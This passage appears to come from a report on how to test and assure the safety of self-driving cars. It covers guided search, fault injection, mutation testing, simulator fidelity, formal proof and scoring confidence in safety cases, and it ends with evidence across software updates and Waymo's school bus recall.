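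The 4,394 failures also represent fewer than 4,394 defects. Once the algorithm finds a failure, it keeps returning to that failure to look for a more likely version, and Moss and colleagues note that some of the failures barely differ. How soon the first failure appears is more relevant for judging a search that found nothing, since a search that needs 5,000 runs to reach its first failure will find nothing in 4,000.

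Guided search has a much smaller advantage on this measure. Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, compared adaptive stress testing with random search in six traffic scenarios. They tested a simple model of a driver and repeated each search five times, with 1,000 runs each time:

| Scenario | Runs that failed: random | Runs that failed: guided | First failure: random | First failure: guided |
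|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a junction | 0.5% | 34% | Run 84 | Run 59 |
| Turning at a T-junction, oncoming car | 3.2% | 17% | Run 71 | Run 35 |
| Turning left at a T-junction | 11% | 75% | Run 15 | Run 8 |
| Stopping on a highway | 2.2% | 8.6% | Run 36 | Run 30 |
| Merging onto a highway | 0.2% | 10% | Run 207 | Run 292 |
| Pedestrian on a crossing | 19% | 70% | Run 6 | Run 6 |

The guided search produced far more failures than random testing in every scenario. It found its first failure clearly sooner in some scenarios, but later in the highway-merging scenario, where failures were rarest. The averages varied so much between repetitions that most of these differences could be due to chance. If a method produces 60 times as many failures as random testing, a regulator shouldn't assume that it is 60 times as likely to find a defect.

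### How much an empty search should count

Bayes' rule shows how the value of an empty search depends on its thoroughness. Let π be the probability, before the search, that the system has a serious defect, and let s be the probability that the search would find such a defect. If the search finds nothing, the probability that a defect is there falls to

π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)]

If π is 50% and s is 90%, an empty search reduces the probability of a defect to 9%. If s is 10%, the probability falls only to 47%, so the developer has learned almost nothing. The number of runs isn't in the formula, so more runs help only to the extent that they raise s.

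A search that found nothing can become weaker evidence of safety when a better tool appears. Suppose a developer believed that its search had a 90% chance of finding a serious defect, but a new tool then finds several that the same kind of search had missed in similar software. If the developer lowers that estimate to 30%, the probability that its own system has a defect rises from 9% to 41%, though neither the software nor the test results have changed. The developer can regain some confidence if it runs the new tool on its own system and finds nothing.

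### Planted faults

The developer needs to estimate s, and the most direct way is to hide faults in the software and see how many the testers find. Fault injection has a different purpose, which is to test whether the car can cope with an error.

Suppose a developer plants 50 faults without telling the testers what they are. The testers find 40 of them, or 80%, along with 120 real faults. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the 120 are also about 80% of the total:

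120 × 50 / 40 = 150

About 30 real faults would then remain. The calculation is the same as in capture-recapture, with the planted faults in place of one team's list. With only 50 planted faults, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%, so about 15 to 60 real faults could remain.

The error can be much larger if planted faults are easier to find than real ones. If the testers find 80% of planted faults but only 40% of real ones, the 120 real faults they found come from a total of 300, and 180 remain instead of 30. There are good reasons to expect this. Engineers plant faults they can imagine, and testers at the same company have probably imagined them too. Researchers often choose faults that show up quickly, as Hawkins and Alexander did in picking the seven easiest to trigger. Real faults still in a mature system have also survived every earlier round of testing, while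 planted ones are new.

It is also hard to plant a missing feature that nobody has thought of. Kim and colleagues attributed six of the 30 new bugs they found in the two driving systems to features the developers had never implemented. For example, neither system tried to avoid a vehicle approaching from behind or from the side, even when its sensors had detected the vehicle. An engineer who plants faults by altering existing code would not produce a bug like this.

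Planted faults can also test one part of a search and leave the rest untested. To check the part of DriveFuzz that detects misbehaviour, the researchers created 500 scenarios with deliberate errors, such as switching off traffic-light detection or forcing the car to steer left. It detected 496 of them. This is good evidence that the fuzzer detects blatant misbehaviour, but it doesn't show whether the fuzzer would have created the situations in which a subtle defect appears.

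Developers could get a more realistic estimate by restoring defects that caused failures on the road and have since been fixed. They would have to remove any tests written for those defects and use testers who don't remember them. Even then, the sample would contain only defects that somebody eventually found.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing automates the planting. A tool makes thousands of copies of a program, each with one small change, such as "less than" in place of "less than or equal to". Testers then run their tests on every copy, which is called a mutant, and calculate

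mutation score = mutants that fail a test / (all mutants − mutants that behave like the original)

If a tool makes 1,000 mutants and 50 of them behave exactly like the original, 950 are left for the tests to catch. Catching 855 of those gives a score of 90%.

A surviving mutant can reveal a gap in testing that coverage measures miss. In the earlier emergency-braking program, the version with "exclusive or" in place of "or" passed all four tests that gave full MC/DC. Testers who saw that this mutant had survived would know to add a fifth test.

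The method works less well for a complete driving system. At 150 seconds per simulation, running 100 scenarios on each of 1,000 mutants would take about 174 days on one simulator. The tool also can't change what a neural network has learned, because that isn't written in lines of code. Testers can alter the network's weights or training data instead, but it isn't clear that the resulting errors resemble the ones that networks learn in training. Neither small code changes nor faults planted by hand can represent a missing requirement.

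### When targeted tests beat random driving

Zhao and colleagues show that hard, targeted tests find more than the same number of random ones only if each is more likely to hit the failure region. In the single-region model described earlier, a targeted test hits the region with probability d, and the expected risk after t tests is q(1 − d)^t. A random scenario hits the region with probability q, so the expected risk after t random tests is q(1 − q)^t. Targeted testing therefore leaves less risk only if d is greater than q.

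For example, take a defect that causes 100 failures per million scenarios in ordinary use, and give each method 10,000 tests:

| Method | Chance that one test hits the defect | Chance of finding it | Expected failures per million afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random driving | 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 37 |
| Well-targeted tests | 1 in 1,000 | More than 99.9% | Less than 0.01 |
| Badly targeted tests | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 90 |

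Difficult tests can still be badly targeted. If testers concentrate on sudden cut-ins and pedestrians at night, they may rarely test the car on a quiet road, where it might brake for a shadow. Li and colleagues found that five of the eight autopilots they tested sometimes failed an easier case after passing a harder one. In those five, this happened in 1.7% to 7.3% of test cases. For systems like these, a search confined to the hardest cases could miss defects that ordinary traffic would reveal.

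The comparison changes if one kind of test is much cheaper. When the probabilities are small, targeted testing does better if the number of targeted tests times d exceeds the number of random tests times q. The badly targeted search in the table would need more than 100,000 simulations to do better than 10,000 road scenarios, and developers may well be able to afford that many simulations. But if the simulator can't reproduce the failure, d is zero and running more simulations won't help.

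Finding more defects also does not necessarily remove more risk. Most of the faults that Adams found in IBM systems would each cause a failure only about once every 5,000 years, so fixing 100 of them would prevent one failure every 50 years. Fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten in that time. A targeted search could find 100 of the rare faults and still miss the common one, which random driving tends to find first.

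Rare faults matter more in a large fleet. If 10,000 cars ran continuously, each "5,000-year" fault would cause about two failures a year, and if those failures always killed someone, the fault would be well worth fixing. A developer that reports how many defects it found should therefore also say how often each would have caused a failure and how serious that failure would have been.

### Does a failure rate in simulation match the road?

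Nearly all of these searches take place in simulators, which can have defects too. In one of the crashes that Kim and colleagues found, Autoware kept steering further left as the car drifted off course, but the simulator, CARLA, had not applied the commands properly. Searchers notice false alarms like this one because they investigate crashes, but they are much less likely to notice when a simulator makes a dangerous car look safe, since there is no crash to investigate.

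Some regulators require evidence that a simulator is credible, and Zhao and colleagues propose a measure that could provide it, called Risk Estimation Fidelity. The developer chooses a tolerance ε and an error probability α. The simulator passes if its estimated failure rate θ̂ₛ is close enough to the rate estimated from the road, θ̂ᵣ:

Pr(|θ̂ₛ − θ̂ᵣ| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

They illustrate it with invented figures, a tolerance of 2 percentage points and a required probability of 95%:

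1. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4%.
2. It has 45 near misses in 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios, a rate of 2.25%. Allowing for chance, the probability that the difference is within the tolerance is about 83%, so the simulator fails.
3. With 4,000 simulated scenarios and 102 near misses, the probability rises to 91%, which is still too low.
4. The developer improves the simulator and runs 2,000 new scenarios, with 58 near misses. The rate is now 2.9%, the probability just exceeds 95%, and the simulator passes.
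5. The developer runs 50,000 scenarios and sees 1,415 near misses. This gives a 95% interval of 2.69% to 2.98% for the simulated failure rate.
6. To allow for the difference between simulation and road, the developer extends the interval by 2 points on each side. The result is a 90% interval of 0.69% to 4.98% for the real failure rate.

The 500 road scenarios alone give a 90% interval of about 2.1% to 4.7%, which the developer could have calculated at the start. After more than 50,000 simulations, the final interval is about 60% wider.

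With this method, the combined interval can never be narrower than the one from the road data. To pass at 95%, the tolerance must be at least 1.96 times the standard error of the road estimate, even if the two estimated rates are identical, while the 90% interval from the road data extends only 1.645 standard errors on each side. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a smaller tolerance or more simulated data would make the combined interval more useful, but neither can remove this limit. More road tests would allow a smaller tolerance, but they would also narrow the interval from the road data.

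The simulator could also pass by luck if the developer keeps adjusting it and comparing it with the same 500 road scenarios, because it may eventually match the near misses in that sample without becoming more realistic. A fresh set of road scenarios would be a fairer test. For rarer events, 500 scenarios would be far too few. If a car crashes in one scenario per million, a tolerance of 2 percentage points is 20,000 times the crash rate.

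Even if the rates matched perfectly, the simulator might still be poor at finding defects. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that simulated and real tests could give similar estimates while detecting very different failures. For example, the near misses on the road might all involve merging lorries, while those in simulation all involve pedestrians. To find out whether the simulator can reveal real defects, a developer would do better to recreate the conditions of known road failures in it and count how many recur.

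### Where proof can replace search

Developers can prove that some parts of a driving system are free of a particular defect instead of searching for it. In a machine-checked proof, the developer states precisely what the program must do and writes a logical argument that it always does so. A separate program then checks every step of the argument. The conclusion covers every input the statement describes, including those no tester would have tried.

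The emergency-braking program is an easy case because its rule has three conditions, which give only eight combinations. Anyone who tried to prove that the "exclusive or" version follows the rule would fail at the combination that the four tests left out. The same approach could catch some of the bugs that DriveFuzz found. To save computation, the CARLA driving program looked for obstacles only in the car's own lane, so it could hit a vehicle in another lane while turning at a junction. An attempt to prove that the planner never chooses a path through a detected obstacle would have failed because of this shortcut.

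Proof can also cover a continuous range of situations if engineers design the system to allow it. If a car brakes at a constant rate b, its speed v′ after travelling a distance x from an initial speed v is given by

v′² = v² − 2bx

Braking for 10 metres and then another 20 therefore has the same effect as braking for 30 metres, and a car that can stop safely from its top speed can also stop from every point along the way. Li and colleagues found that seven of the eight autopilots didn't behave like this. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 m/s when it began braking at that speed than when it had begun at 30 m/s. For Autoware, the difference was 22 metres. They warn that without consistent braking, checking even this simple manoeuvre could take infinitely many tests, and they recommend that developers design autopilots to be consistent from the start.

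Perception is much harder to cover with proofs. To prove that a camera system always detects pedestrians, someone would have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, and no one has a definition that covers every posture, outfit and lighting condition. Developers can prove narrower statements, such as that a small change in brightness doesn't alter the network's answer for a particular image, but such a proof can hold even when that answer is wrong.

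A proof about the planner also depends on the data the planner receives from the rest of the car. Autoware could lose track of its position when it drove under a bridge, probably because it did not use altitude. Even a planner with a flawless proof would then have steered correctly for the wrong position. A proof also wouldn't show that the car should try to avoid vehicles approaching from behind, unless someone had included this requirement in the statement to be proved.

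Even with a proof, developers still have to search for situations in which its assumptions are false. Suppose a proof assumes that the brakes can always slow the car by 6 metres per second every second. From 20 metres per second, the car should stop in 33 metres. On a wet road where the brakes can slow it by only 4 metres per second every second, the car needs 50 metres, so it would hit a stopped lorry if it began braking 40 metres away.

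## Can confidence in a safety case be scored?

Developers combine mileage, test results, guided searches and proofs into a structured argument called a safety case. An assessor then has to judge how far to trust the argument, and researchers have proposed several ways to turn that judgement into a number. Some of these methods count the doubts a developer has looked for and resolved, which comes close to measuring how thoroughly the developer has searched for defects.

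### A safety case for one traffic rule

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, describe three parts of such a case: claims about the system, evidence such as measurements, and an argument that connects the two. A case for a single driving rule could look like this:

- **Top claim:** Within its ODD, the car stops for every school bus whose red lights are flashing and waits until they go off.
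- **Argument:** The claim holds because (1) the car detects the bus and its lights in time, (2) its brakes can stop it before it reaches the bus, and (3) once stopped, it waits for the lights to go off.
- **Evidence:** Recordings of 2,000 buses support the first subclaim, track tests support the second, and 500 simulated encounters support the third.

The argument also needs what Bloomfield and Rushby call a side-claim, here that the three subclaims cover every way of breaking the rule. This side-claim is false, because a car could detect an oncoming bus, wrongly decide that the rule applies only to buses in its own lane, and drive past even though all three subclaims were true.

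Evidence can also support a narrower claim than it seems to. Suppose the developer collected its 2,000 recordings by searching the fleet's logs for vehicles that the software had labelled as school buses. The software would do very well on the recordings, because any bus it had missed would be absent. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the same problem with American warplanes in the Second World War. The planes that returned had the fewest bullet holes per square foot in their engines, because planes with heavy engine damage had not come back.

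A safety case may need a separate claim about school buses even if the car's overall crash rate is low. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine automated cars that halve total deaths, but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses. Few people would accept these cars, despite the lower death toll.

### Checking the argument's assumptions in service

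UL 4600, a safety standard from Underwriters Laboratories, defines safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are measurements that developers trace to particular parts of the safety case. In *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020), Koopman describes several kinds, which could apply to school buses as follows:

| What the indicator tracks | School bus example |
|---|---|
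| Crashes, near misses and traffic violations | How often a car passes a bus with flashing lights, even if nobody is hurt |
| Faults and errors that the design assumed were rare | How often one sensor misses a bus that the other two detect |
| Surprises | How often the software's label for a vehicle flickers between "bus" and "lorry" |
| Recoveries | How often the car resorts to an emergency stop, and how often that works |

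The developer therefore needs to keep counting surprises after release and show that they arrive at a tolerable rate. The other indicators can expose a false assumption before it causes harm. Koopman gives the example of a car with two computers, either of which can drive it alone. The safety case assumes that each fails once a year, but in service each fails every ten minutes. A passenger might notice nothing all day. If a failed computer takes one second to restart and the failures are independent, both will be down together about every two days, instead of about once in 16 million years as the safety case implies.

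An indicator tests only what somebody thought to measure. If the developer never considered school buses, it would probably not have counted how often its cars drove past them.

### Counting doubts

Before release, developers can also look for reasons the argument might be wrong. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein call such a reason a defeater in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012). A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, an undermining defeater attacks the evidence, and an undercutting defeater describes conditions in which the claim could be false even though the evidence is sound. Their method, which they later named eliminative argumentation, follows Francis Bacon's idea that confidence in a hypothesis grows as people remove reasons to doubt it. If a developer has raised n doubts and eliminated i of them, its confidence is i/n.

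For the school bus claim, a developer might raise six:

| Doubt | Kind | Eliminated? |
|---|---|---|
| The car fails to stop when low sun washes out the lights | Rebutting | Yes, by tests at dawn and dusk |
| The car fails to stop for an oncoming bus | Rebutting | Yes, after engineers corrected the rule |
| The car fails to stop when a lorry hides the lights until late | Rebutting | No |
| The tests used only one model of bus | Undercutting | Yes, by tests with other models |
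| The scoring software counted slow passes as stops | Undermining | Yes, by watching the recordings |
| The results come from an earlier release | Undermining | No |

The score is 4/6. Goodenough and colleagues stress that this is not a 67% probability that the claim is true. They also say the score should not be simplified to 2/3, because that would hide how many doubts are still open.

They argue that the count describes progress better than a probability does. For example, a program might have four blocks of code, each with a one in 1,000 chance of containing an error that any run of the block would reveal. Before any testing, the program is 99.6% likely to be free of such errors. A test that runs three of the blocks and finds no errors raises this only to 99.9%, while the count rises from 0/4 to 3/4.

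The weakness of the score is that the developer chooses n. A rival that raised only the first two doubts in the table and eliminated both would score a perfect 2/2 despite searching less thoroughly. If the first developer then thought of a seventh doubt, such as a bus with a broken light, its score would fall to 4/7 even though it had learned something useful. It could raise its score to 14/17 by adding ten trivial doubts and dismissing them all. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, quotes a reply from the method's proponents that developers would not pad their cases in this way. That may be true of engineers using the count for their own benefit, but it is much less safe to assume if a licence depends on the score.

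The score depends on how the analyst lists doubts, even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. Goodenough and colleagues point out that their four-block program has two possible paths, and that the same test covers one of them. An analyst who listed doubts by path would report 1/2 instead of 3/4. They conclude that these scores cannot be compared directly. Extra evidence also doesn't raise the score once a doubt is gone. If 15,000 successful tests eliminate a doubt about the failure rate, another 15,000 leave the score unchanged, although by the rule of three they would halve the upper bound on that rate.

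Graydon traces the problem to a change in definition. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who formalised Bacon's idea, meant i/n as a rank. His tests run in a fixed order of importance, and each includes the conditions of all those before it. For school buses, the first test might use a bus in daylight, the second might add different weather, and the third might add different times of day. A car that passed the third would have better support than one that passed only the second, but not 50% better, and the ranks can't be added. Goodenough and colleagues dropped the fixed order and counted every doubt equally. Graydon recommends giving their measure a different name and telling regulators that its validity still needs careful study.

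### Assurance 2.0 and the doubts that remain

Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 partly because they had seen existing methods struggle with new technology. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes safety cases as "floundering" when applied to autonomous systems that rely on machine learning. The method requires each step of the argument to be deductive, meaning that the parent claim must be true if the subclaims and side-claim are true. Developers then search for defeaters until they are confident that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision.

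Some doubts will remain, and the developer has to show that each poses little risk, considering both the chance that its assessment is wrong and the worst that could result. Bloomfield and Rushby treat a doubt above the threshold for concern as a defeater that the developer must fix. Smaller doubts can still add up, and they write of one kind that "10 might be OK, but not 100". Suppose the threshold is one death per billion miles and each small doubt could add 0.05 to that rate. Ten would use up half of the allowance, and a hundred would add up to five times the allowance. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to advanced AI models, suggests monitoring the safety case in operation to address doubts about how conditions will change after release.

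This test is more demanding than counting doubts, but it still doesn't measure whether the developer has found the doubts that matter. An argument that goes through hazards one by one needs a side-claim that the list of hazards is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a developer might support this claim by showing that it diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. That is evidence of effort and good practice, but a diligent team can still overlook a hazard that its method doesn't reveal.

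### Putting probabilities on the argument

A probability of being wrong would be useful even if it were small. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give this formula for the overall risk:

R = P · R₁ + (1 − P) · R₂

P is the probability that the argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is, and R₂ is the risk if it isn't. Suppose a developer argues that its car will illegally pass one stopped school bus in a million. Without this argument, an assessor would expect one in 1,000. If the assessor is 99% confident in the argument, the overall risk is about 11 in a million. Ten of those 11 come from the 1% doubt, so halving that doubt would reduce the overall risk far more than halving the rate the developer claims.

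Calculating P is the hard part. Bloomfield and Rushby originally multiplied the confidence in all the parts. With 95% confidence in each of the three school bus subclaims and 90% in the side-claim, the result is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 77%

A more cautious version subtracts the sum of the doubts from 100%, which gives 75%. Both methods tend to give more detailed arguments lower scores. An argument with 20 parts at 95% each scores 36% by multiplication and zero by subtracting the doubts. Deleting the braking subclaim and its tests from the school bus case would raise the product from 77% to 81%, even though the argument would no longer be valid. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use.

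Their 2025 method uses different formulas for different kinds of reasoning. If two subclaims address the same concern in different ways, such as testing and automated code analysis, the combined confidence can be higher than the confidence in either alone. If the subclaims cover different concerns, the method takes a weighted average. Suppose an assessor has 99% confidence that the car stops for buses travelling in its own direction and 90% confidence that it stops for oncoming buses, and the first subclaim covers 60% of the concerns. The weighted average is 95.4%, and multiplying it by 90% confidence in the side-claim gives about 86%.

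The best-known criticism comes from Graydon and Holloway at NASA, who examined 12 earlier proposals and found that every one could produce implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby respond to several of their counterexamples:

- **One weak part among many.** If an argument has 19 strong subclaims and one very weak one, an average remains high. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors using Assurance 2.0 would reject the weak subclaim before calculating anything.
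- **Arbitrary division.** Two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. Splitting the first into ten, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because each smaller set of tests would justify less confidence than the whole.
- **An incomplete list of hazards.** In one method, reducing confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01% reduced confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. With the 2025 method, the result would fall from 89.9% to 0.009%.

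The first two replies depend on an assessor noticing the weak subclaim or lowering the numbers after a split, because the formula includes neither step. The third is an improvement, because a poor search for hazards now reduces the score in proportion. But confidence that the list is complete is still an expert's estimate. Working from the same documents, an assessor who put that confidence at 50% would get 45% for the whole system, and another who put it at 85% would get 76.5%.

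Supporters of numerical scores can point to the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, in which, as Bloomfield and Rushby mention, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. Bloomfield and Rushby also mention the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather. The evidence for methods for calculating confidence is weak. Graydon and Holloway note in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* that proponents usually offer an example with a plausible result instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study.

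Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2024 that the absolute values of their own figures meant little and that the purpose was to compare arguments about the same system, or parts of one argument. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), a related paper on software that checks safety cases, states that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement.

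### Confirmation bias and independent review

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects that safety cases invite confirmation bias. Engineers asked to argue that a car is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She would rather they tried to show that it is unsafe.

Searching for defeaters is a partial answer, because it makes developers argue against their own case. Independent assessors provide a further check. In the process Bloomfield and Rushby describe, assessors review the developer's case instead of rebuilding it, but they can commission separate analyses that produce new evidence. They can also read the record of doubts the developer has already examined. Reading it saves time, but it might steer them towards those doubts and away from the ones the developer missed.

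The word "independent" can describe very different assessors. Koopman notes that the people who judge whether a system meets a standard may be the system's own engineers, an internal team whose manager wants the system to pass, a properly separated internal group or a qualified outside firm. He advises as much independence as possible for life-critical systems. He also warns that a company may claim to meet a standard when the assessment covered only its hardware.

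An assessor could make the count of doubts more informative by listing doubts before seeing the developer's list. Suppose the developer raises 40, the assessor raises 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The capture-recapture formula gives an estimated total of 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. Together they raised 46, so about four are probably missing. The developer could no longer improve its score by raising fewer doubts, since a short list would leave more doubts for the assessor to find. The estimate would be too low if both had the same training and therefore overlooked the same doubts.

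Much less is known about how often reviewers catch a flawed argument. The experiments, surveys and interviews that Bloomfield and Rushby cite mainly cover people's opinions and experiences of assessing safety cases, and few participants were enthusiastic about numerical scores. A more direct test would be to plant flaws in a safety case, such as a missing subclaim or results from the wrong release, and count how many the reviewers found. The test would need a fairly large number of flaws, because if reviewers found 12 of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. As with software faults, real flaws might also be harder to find than planted ones.

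### What one developer discloses

Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, has publicly described two tools that it calls core elements of its safety case. Smith's *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns* describes the first as a risk model that estimates how often a truck meets each kind of scenario, how likely it is to crash there and how severe the crash would be. Kodiak compares the results with human drivers. The model also tracks its own uncertainty, so that a lack of evidence counts against the truck. This avoids the main flaw in counting doubts, provided the model includes the scenario in question.

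The second tool, BreakPoint, searches for scenarios that nobody has included yet. It injects faults in simulation and steers the search towards collisions. Smith reports that it found a rare case in which the truck could misjudge the speed of a stalled vehicle. The search took minutes, and Kodiak estimates that the situation would have come up only once in tens of thousands of miles.

That discovery is good evidence that BreakPoint can find defects road testing would be slow to reveal. Smith doesn't report how many failure modes BreakPoint has found, how many simulations it ran, how often it finds a known defect or what crash rates the risk model predicts, so an outsider can't estimate how many similar defects the search has missed.

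## What happens to the evidence when the software changes?

Test results, mileage and safety cases all describe a particular release. When a developer replaces that release, the new software may remove some defects and add others, so the old evidence carries over only if nothing important got worse. Waiting for fresh evidence leaves known defects in cars on the road, but updating quickly puts software in those cars that has almost no record of its own.

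### How often developers release

Waymo's recall filings give the dates of some of its software releases. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the report Waymo had to file with the US regulator, NHTSA, for its school bus recall, lists a driverless release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, and another of 5 November, which it sent out ahead of its normal schedule. The releases are dated 11 weeks apart, and there may have been others between them. Tesla, whose system needs an attentive driver, moved from version 14.1 in October 2025 to 14.2 in November, with several smaller versions in between.

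Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened its investigation. At that pace, a release would collect about 22 million miles in 11 weeks, which is 8% of the 275 million death-free miles needed to match the US fatality rate by the rule of three. No single release could meet the target at that rate.

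### Three ways to treat the old miles

Suppose release A has driven 76 million miles without a death. In the earlier example of conservative Bayesian inference, this raised an assessor's confidence that the car was at least as safe as a human driver from 90% to 95%. The developer now replaces A with release B, and the assessor has three options:

- **Discard the old miles.** Confidence returns to 90%, provided that the evidence behind that figure also applies to B.
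- **Keep them all.** Confidence stays at 95%, which treats B as if it were A.
- **Discount them.** The assessor estimates the probability that B is no worse than A and multiplies it by 95%. As before, the assessor takes the worst case, in which a worse B is only slightly more dangerous than a human driver.

The table shows how far B would then have to drive without a death to reach 95%. It assumes that an update is equally likely to make things worse whether or not A was safe.

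| Treatment of the old miles | Confidence in B at release | Further miles needed | Time at two million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | 90% | 76 million | 38 weeks |
| Keep all | 95% | None | None |
| Discount, 99% sure B is no worse | 94% | 19 million | 9 weeks |
| Discount, 95% sure | 90% | 73 million | 37 weeks |
| Discount, 90% sure | 86% | 119 million | 60 weeks |

Discounting saves a lot of driving only if the assessor is nearly certain that the update made the software no worse. At 95% certainty, using the old miles saves just three million miles of new driving, and at 90% the assessor would do better to discard them. The doubts also accumulate over successive releases. If each of ten releases has a 99% chance of being no worse than the one before, the chance that none of them made the software worse is about 90%.

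A developer's history is unlikely to justify 99% confidence that a new release introduces no serious defect. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 releases without a serious new defect, or 25 years of monthly releases, to show that fewer than 1% introduce one. The assessor would therefore have to rely mostly on an analysis of what changed. This is feasible when engineers alter one rule in a program, but harder when they retrain a neural network, because retraining can change its response to any input.

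Developers who claim that an update is "no worse" also have to specify what it is no worse at. An update could lower the overall crash rate by halving rear-end crashes, yet make the car worse around school buses.

### Regression testing

Engineers usually start checking an update with regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests on the new version. These tests normally include the situations in which every previously fixed defect appeared, in case one returns. Simulators make it practical to repeat the tests for every change.

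Regression tests are good at detecting when a change breaks behaviour that somebody thought to test. If a new fault affects one in 100 simulated encounters with school buses, a set of 500 such encounters has a 99% chance of revealing it. If the fault appears only in an unusual arrangement of traffic that occurs in one encounter in 10,000, the chance is 5%. Repeating the same 500 encounters for each release doesn't improve these odds, and engineers who keep adjusting the software until it passes may end up fitting it to the tests.

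### Shadow running

In shadow running, the new software receives live sensor data while the old software drives. Engineers compare what the new version would have done with what the old one did. This tests the new version in ordinary traffic, including situations that nobody had simulated, and its mistakes can't hurt anyone.

The main difficulty is reviewing the results. If the two versions disagree once every 100 miles, two million miles would produce 20,000 disagreements, many of them harmless differences in speed or position. If a dangerous fault caused ten of the 20,000 and staff review 1,000 at random, they have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. Sorting the disagreements by likely severity would help, but only for dangers that the sorting rules cover.

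Shadow running also cannot show what would have happened if the new version had acted on a different decision. If the new version would have pulled out but the old one waited, the other drivers reacted to a car that waited. Engineers have to simulate what would have followed, and they can't be sure the simulator is realistic.

### What a staged rollout can detect

In a staged rollout, the developer installs the new release on part of the fleet and watches for problems before extending it to more vehicles. A defect that causes a failure with probability p per mile has a 1 − e^(−pm) chance of showing up at least once in a stage of m miles, by the formula behind the rule of three.

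For a fleet of 2,000 cars that drives two million miles a week, a one-week stage would have these chances:

| Average distance between failures | 5% of the fleet (100,000 miles) | 25% (500,000 miles) | Whole fleet (2 million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | 63% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 million miles | 10% | 39% | 86% |
| 10 million miles | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 100 million miles | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |

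A small rollout stage therefore catches blatant faults and misses most others. It does limit the harm, since updating 5% of the fleet causes about 5% of the failures that updating all of it would. The cars in the first stage also have to encounter the right conditions, because a hundred cars in Phoenix in July would reveal little about how the software handles snow or school buses.

Detecting a change in the crash rate takes much longer than noticing a single strange event. Waymo recorded 183 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, or about 0.67 per million miles. A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm would need about 14 million miles on the new release to have an 80% chance of detecting that an update had doubled this rate. The whole fleet would take seven weeks to drive that far, and a rollout stage covering 5% of the fleet would take more than two and a half years. During a rollout, developers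 must therefore rely mainly on near misses, traffic violations and other unexpected behaviour.

### Waymo's school bus recall

Waymo's recalls show how these problems arise. In the United States, a recall is a formal remedy for a safety defect, but a robotaxi company that owns its fleet need not take any car to a workshop to carry one out. The table lists Waymo's five recalls from December 2025 to November 2026. The company had also issued earlier recalls, including one over how its software predicted the movement of a towed vehicle.

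| Filed | Vehicles | Problem | Remedy at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving past stopped school buses | Software already updated |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Entering flooded lanes on faster roads | Restrictions on where and when cars drove |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | Software update and operational changes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving, final remedy pending |
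| November 2026 | 4,488 | Responding to manual traffic control | Software already updated |

The school bus defect came from Waymo's August 2025 release, which changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Waymo's cars already had separate features to avoid holding up priority vehicles such as buses. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Tests of those features with the old predictions would have shown them working well, but the results no longer applied after the release.

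On 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo later identified this as the first known case of the defect. The software release was about a month old by then, so its early deployment had apparently not exposed it. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the defect between 25 September and 14 November, or about one per 1.2 million miles if the fleet drove two million miles a week. At that rate, a one-week trial in 5% of the fleet would have had only an 8% chance of producing a citation.

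In October, engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often, and found the cause. A safety committee approved a fix on 30 October, and Waymo installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November. Going back to the software used before the August release would in principle also have removed the defect, but it would have undone any improvements in that release. Waymo reported no collisions.

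NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October after media reports. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo had assured the district, in a letter dated 5 November, that updates were in place. Some of the cars involved may not have had the new software, because the rollout still had 12 days to go. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at the times the district had asked it to avoid and whether it would file a recall for the fix.

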